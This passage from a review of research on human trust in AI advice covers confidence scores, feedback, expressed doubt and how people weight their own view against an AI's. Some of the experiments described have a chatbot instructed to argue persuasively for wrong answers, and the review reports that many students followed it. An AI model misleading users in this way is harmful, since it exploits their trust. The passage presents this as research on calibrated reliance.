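An earlier experiment gives stronger evidence that the number itself matters. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 online workers predict whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made 20 practice predictions and then 40 that counted, and learned the right answer each time. They could replace their own prediction with a program's. Half of them also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, which showed how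 many times out of ten the program was right about similar people.

Workers who saw the program's confidence score chose its prediction more often when the score was above 80%, while workers who didn't see the score chose the prediction about equally often at high and low confidence. Both groups had cases from the same range of confidence levels, so the difference comes from showing the score. Some workers also had to decide, without seeing the prediction, whether to let the program answer, and high scores made them more willing to let it. A score can therefore persuade people even when they can't see the answer to judge whether it is plausible.

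The workers were right to follow high scores, but the scores did not make their final predictions more accurate. The workers had little to gain from them. The researchers had drawn equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so the program was right 75% of the time. The workers alone were right 65% of the time. A worker who was right 65% of the time in every band could reach about 77% by following the program only when its score was above 65%, two points better than following it every time. The real workers had even less to gain, because they found the program's difficult cases difficult too and were less accurate than the program in every band.

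A confidence score should help more when people have information the program lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by telling half of the workers that the program had no data on marital status. Those workers followed the program as often as the others did, which was reasonable, because its accuracy on test data fell only from 84% to 83% without this information.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested probabilities again with more recent systems. They divided 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten difficult visual puzzles. Four groups saw AI answers, which were right for six of the ten puzzles. People without AI help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the groups with AI help solved 53.5% to 60.5%. The group that saw a probability for every possible answer did best, but not reliably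 better than the other groups with AI help. In a separate experiment, 80 people answered ten questions from the law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5. They got 47.0% right when they saw probabilities and 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer.

These groups were small, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. But the probabilities in the puzzle experiment contained information that people didn't use. The researchers calculated that the group shown probabilities would have been 69.5% accurate instead of 60.5% if they had adopted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and kept their own answer otherwise. This figure probably overstates the rule's benefit, because the researchers worked it out afterwards from the same responses.

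Written reasons helped much more than probabilities on the law school questions. People who read explanations from ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right and corrected its wrong answers 47.5% of the time. This fits Yaniv's idea that people discount advice partly because they can't see the reasons behind it. On the visual puzzles, explanations from a language model did not reliably help, and people who read them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors. A written description of a visual pattern may be harder to check than a verbal argument, which people can compare with the wording of the question.

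*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments (2025)* reports an exception to the general pattern. People wrongly rejected an AI system's confident judgments when those judgments accused someone. The study measured resistance by how far people's judgments deviated from the AI's, which is an imperfect measure. Someone who starts at 50 and always moves halfway toward the advice ends up 5 points away from advice of 60 but 22.5 points away from advice of 95, despite giving both the same weight. This flaw wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations in particular. They may worry more about condemning an innocent person than about believing a liar, especially when the program can't share the blame.

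### With and without the right answers

Sah and colleagues found that participants who received no feedback gave about as much weight to advisors who were always wrong as to those who were always right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a chatbot.

In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, on which they did no better than chance. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For the first four discussions, the assigned answers were always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's own answer. Students were told the right answer after each discussion. A second experiment repeated this with 128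 students but did not tell them the right answers.

The fifth question in these experiments was one the student had felt unsure about. A third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many students ended up choosing the model's answer to the fifth question.

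| Fifth question | Feedback | First four answers all right | Half right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and right, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Student sure and right, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Student sure and right, hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
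| Student sure and right, hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

The model's record strongly affected how many students it persuaded when they received feedback, both in conversation and through hints, but made no reliable difference when they received none. The hints contained no arguments and built no rapport, so students seem to have learned simply whether the source's answers were worth following.

But the correction was incomplete. After watching the model get four answers in a row wrong, 61% of students still accepted its answer on a question they felt unsure about.

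The students relied heavily on the assistant from the beginning, and their reliance fell only when they saw mistakes. This resembles the presumption of calibration.

Without feedback, students could sometimes recognize a bad answer, but they did so better on questions they felt sure about. On the first question, they felt very sure of their answers and the model had no track record. In the first two experiments combined, it changed the minds of 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. On the fifth question, where students felt unsure, whether the model was right made no reliable difference to how many changed their minds.

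Without feedback, students thought the accurate assistant was wrong less often than the inaccurate one (3.0 versus 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7), but they were no more likely to follow it. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between what people said about an advisor and how they used the advice.

Jones and colleagues did not vary how confident the model sounded, so their results show that accuracy loses its influence without feedback but not that confidence takes its place. Other studies indirectly support this second part of the prediction. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants received no feedback and used confident advice more often. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a language model's default explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident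 in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged its accuracy better.

People can also judge advice by a description of the advisor's record. In one of their follow-up experiments, Vodrahalli and colleagues told different groups that the same advice about paintings was 65%, 80% or 95% accurate. As the stated accuracy rose, the advice's confidence had less effect on whether people used the advice, and it had no reliable effect in the 95% group. Someone who trusts an advisor completely has little reason to look at the advisor's confidence on each question. Because the estimates come from separate groups, some of the decline could be chance.

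Most people who use a chatbot get neither feedback on its answers nor a reliable description of its past accuracy. Jones and colleagues point out that people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, that financial or career advice may take years to show results, and that some historical or political questions never get a definite answer. Experimental conditions without feedback are therefore probably closer to ordinary use.

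### After a wrong answer

Love and colleagues describe an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people made forecasts and could use an algorithm's forecast instead of their own. Seeing the algorithm make a mistake reduced trust more than seeing a person make the same mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether a confident error reduces trust more than a hesitant one.

Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) studied confident errors in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants in a betting game decided how far to rely on an AI system that showed its confidence. Even a few answers with misleading confidence damaged their trust, which recovered very slowly. Confident wrong answers and hesitant right answers affected trust differently, as they had in the studies of human speakers.

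It is unclear how large the penalty is for a program compared with a person. The commitment account suggests that people might forgive a program more easily, since it has nothing to lose, but Dietvorst and colleagues' result suggests the opposite. None of these experiments had a person and a program make the same error at the same stated confidence.

People may also draw different conclusions from an error depending on why they think it happened. Jones and colleagues told a model to mislead students, then asked the students whether its wrong statements were mistakes or the result of such instructions. Students rated the two explanations almost equally, even after the model had argued for four wrong answers in a row. The signalling account suggests that people trust confidence because they assume the speaker shares their goals. If so, users who can't distinguish a mistake from an attempt to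 mislead can't tell when that assumption is wrong.

### Doubt in words and in numbers

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) tested how people respond when a language model expresses doubt in words. The 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model.

When the search engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically reliable. Gaertig and Simmons had found a comparable difference between an unsure advisor and uncertain advice. Users' lower confidence in the search engine helped them in this case, but it gives companies a reason to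 avoid phrases that express doubt.

Numeric uncertainty seems to do less harm. Gaertig and Simmons found that people followed statistical models slightly more when their forecasts came with a range. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, average trust in the AI was 4.54 out of 5 among people who saw probabilities, 3.95 among those who read written explanations, and 3.67 among those who saw a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the answer. These differences were not reliable, although people found the probabilities clearer. On the law school questions, average trust was 4.00 with probabilities and 4.45 with the model's explanations, but this difference was not reliable either. The researchers report no ratings from people who saw only the AI's answer, so the study can't show whether adding a probability raises or lowers trust.

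These results come from different tasks and systems. None of the experiments had one AI system give the same answer with "I'm not sure" to some people and with "55%" to others, which would test the prediction most directly.

### People's own view against the machine's

Abeliuk and colleagues reported the lowest weight on machine advice, from an eight-month tournament in which people predicted geopolitical and economic events. Only some forecasters could see predictions from statistical models. By comparing them with the other forecasters, the researchers estimated that people gave their own view an average weight of 0.86 and the machine's prediction 0.14. At those weights, a forecaster who thought an event was 40% likely and saw a machine forecast of 80% would end up at about 46%.

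This weight is well below the 0.3 or so that Love and colleagues give as typical in judge-advisor experiments. But the two figures aren't fully comparable. Laboratory participants usually see their own estimate beside the advice, whereas tournament forecasters had to decide how much attention to pay to a machine forecast among other information. The researchers also had to use other people's forecasts to infer what each forecaster would have thought without the machine.

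People also tend to keep their own answers in simpler tasks. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments with the general public, participants used between 34% and 54.5% of the advice, depending on the task and the label. Some of those who didn't change their answers already agreed with the advice and were too sure to move further. Love and colleagues describe a study in which people searching photographs for a camouflaged soldier preferred their own judgment to that of a more accurate computer aid. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved 37.0% of visual puzzles alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. They knew the system had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so if it did as well on these puzzles, they would have solved more by copying it.

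In Zonca and colleagues' study, people gave artificial advisors about as much weight as people usually give advisors with a neutral description. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportion of blue and orange in a display, see a machine's estimate and then revise their own. Most people's answers fitted a model in which they averaged the two estimates, giving the machine's a similar weight whether it was close to theirs or far away.

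By contrast, about 90% of Jones and colleagues' students who received no feedback adopted the model's answer on questions they felt unsure about. This may be partly because they were nearly guessing. Their confidence in their own answer averaged 23 on a scale from 0 to 100, and someone that unsure should give a good advisor close to full weight. When they were sure of their answer, and right, only 42% switched to the model's answer after a conversation with it, and 17% after a hint.

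The form of the advice also matters. A chatbot can answer a user's objections, unlike a program that shows only "alternator, 87%." In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the model with other participants as advisors. Students relied on the model 83% of the time and on the people 65% of the time, and a helpful track record increased reliance on the model more. The experiment did not isolate the effect of labeling an advisor as AI or human, because the model and the people wrote their own arguments, and the model's may have been better.

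The user's own confidence affects the use of AI advice in all of these settings. In Cohen and colleagues' study of 27 people, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. The user's confidence also affects whether they ask for advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan events such as a camping trip and let them request suggestions that GPT-4 had written. People who were less confident in themselves and more confident in AI were more likely to ask.

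Relying on one's own confidence is sensible only if it is a good guide to one's accuracy, and AI advice can change that confidence. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive GPT-4's suggestions or not. The suggestions made people more confident in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each set of suggestions, and people who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

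An AI's confidence may also spread to its users. *Beyond the Steeper Curve (2026)* describes a randomized experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident system stayed more confident after they stopped working with it. Feedback reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Human partners also match each other's confidence, but a hesitant partner can make a person less sure. If a widely used chatbot is almost always confident, its users may all become more confident.

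A user whose self-confidence has risen with the chatbot's might be less influenced by the chatbot on the next question and keep a wrong answer, because people who feel sure are less likely to take advice. Li and colleagues' result, as *Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports it, doesn't show whether this happens.

### Verdicts

Even the 2026 experiments used language models released in 2025, and several studies used simulated advisors. The last column shows where this affects a verdict.

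| Finding about human advisors | Evidence with AI | Verdict | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People follow higher confidence more | Zhang and colleagues and Vodrahalli and colleagues found this; people resisted confident accusations | Holds, with an exception | A 2020 program; mostly averaged human answers labelled as AI |
| Without feedback, confidence stands in for accuracy | Jones and colleagues found that accuracy lost its influence; people overestimated language models' accuracy | Holds in part; no direct test of whether confidence fills the gap | GPT-4.5, under instructions to argue for set answers |
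| Feedback restores accuracy as the guide | Jones and colleagues found large effects, but 61% still followed a model after four errors | Holds, though the correction is incomplete | The same model, with unusually clear records |
| Confident errors cost more | Dhuliawala and colleagues found lasting damage from misleading confidence | Holds in part; the comparison with a person is untested | A 2023 betting game |
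| People mark down unsure speakers but not numeric uncertainty | Kim and colleagues found a penalty for "I'm not sure"; ranges did not hurt statistical models | Holds in part; no direct comparison of words and numbers | A fictional search engine; simple forecasting models |
| People favor their own view over advice | Abeliuk and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.14 on machine forecasts; Jones and colleagues found that unsure students usually gave way to a chatbot | Holds for bare estimates; fails in conversation when users are unsure | Forecasting models from before 2020; artificial advisors; GPT-4.5 |
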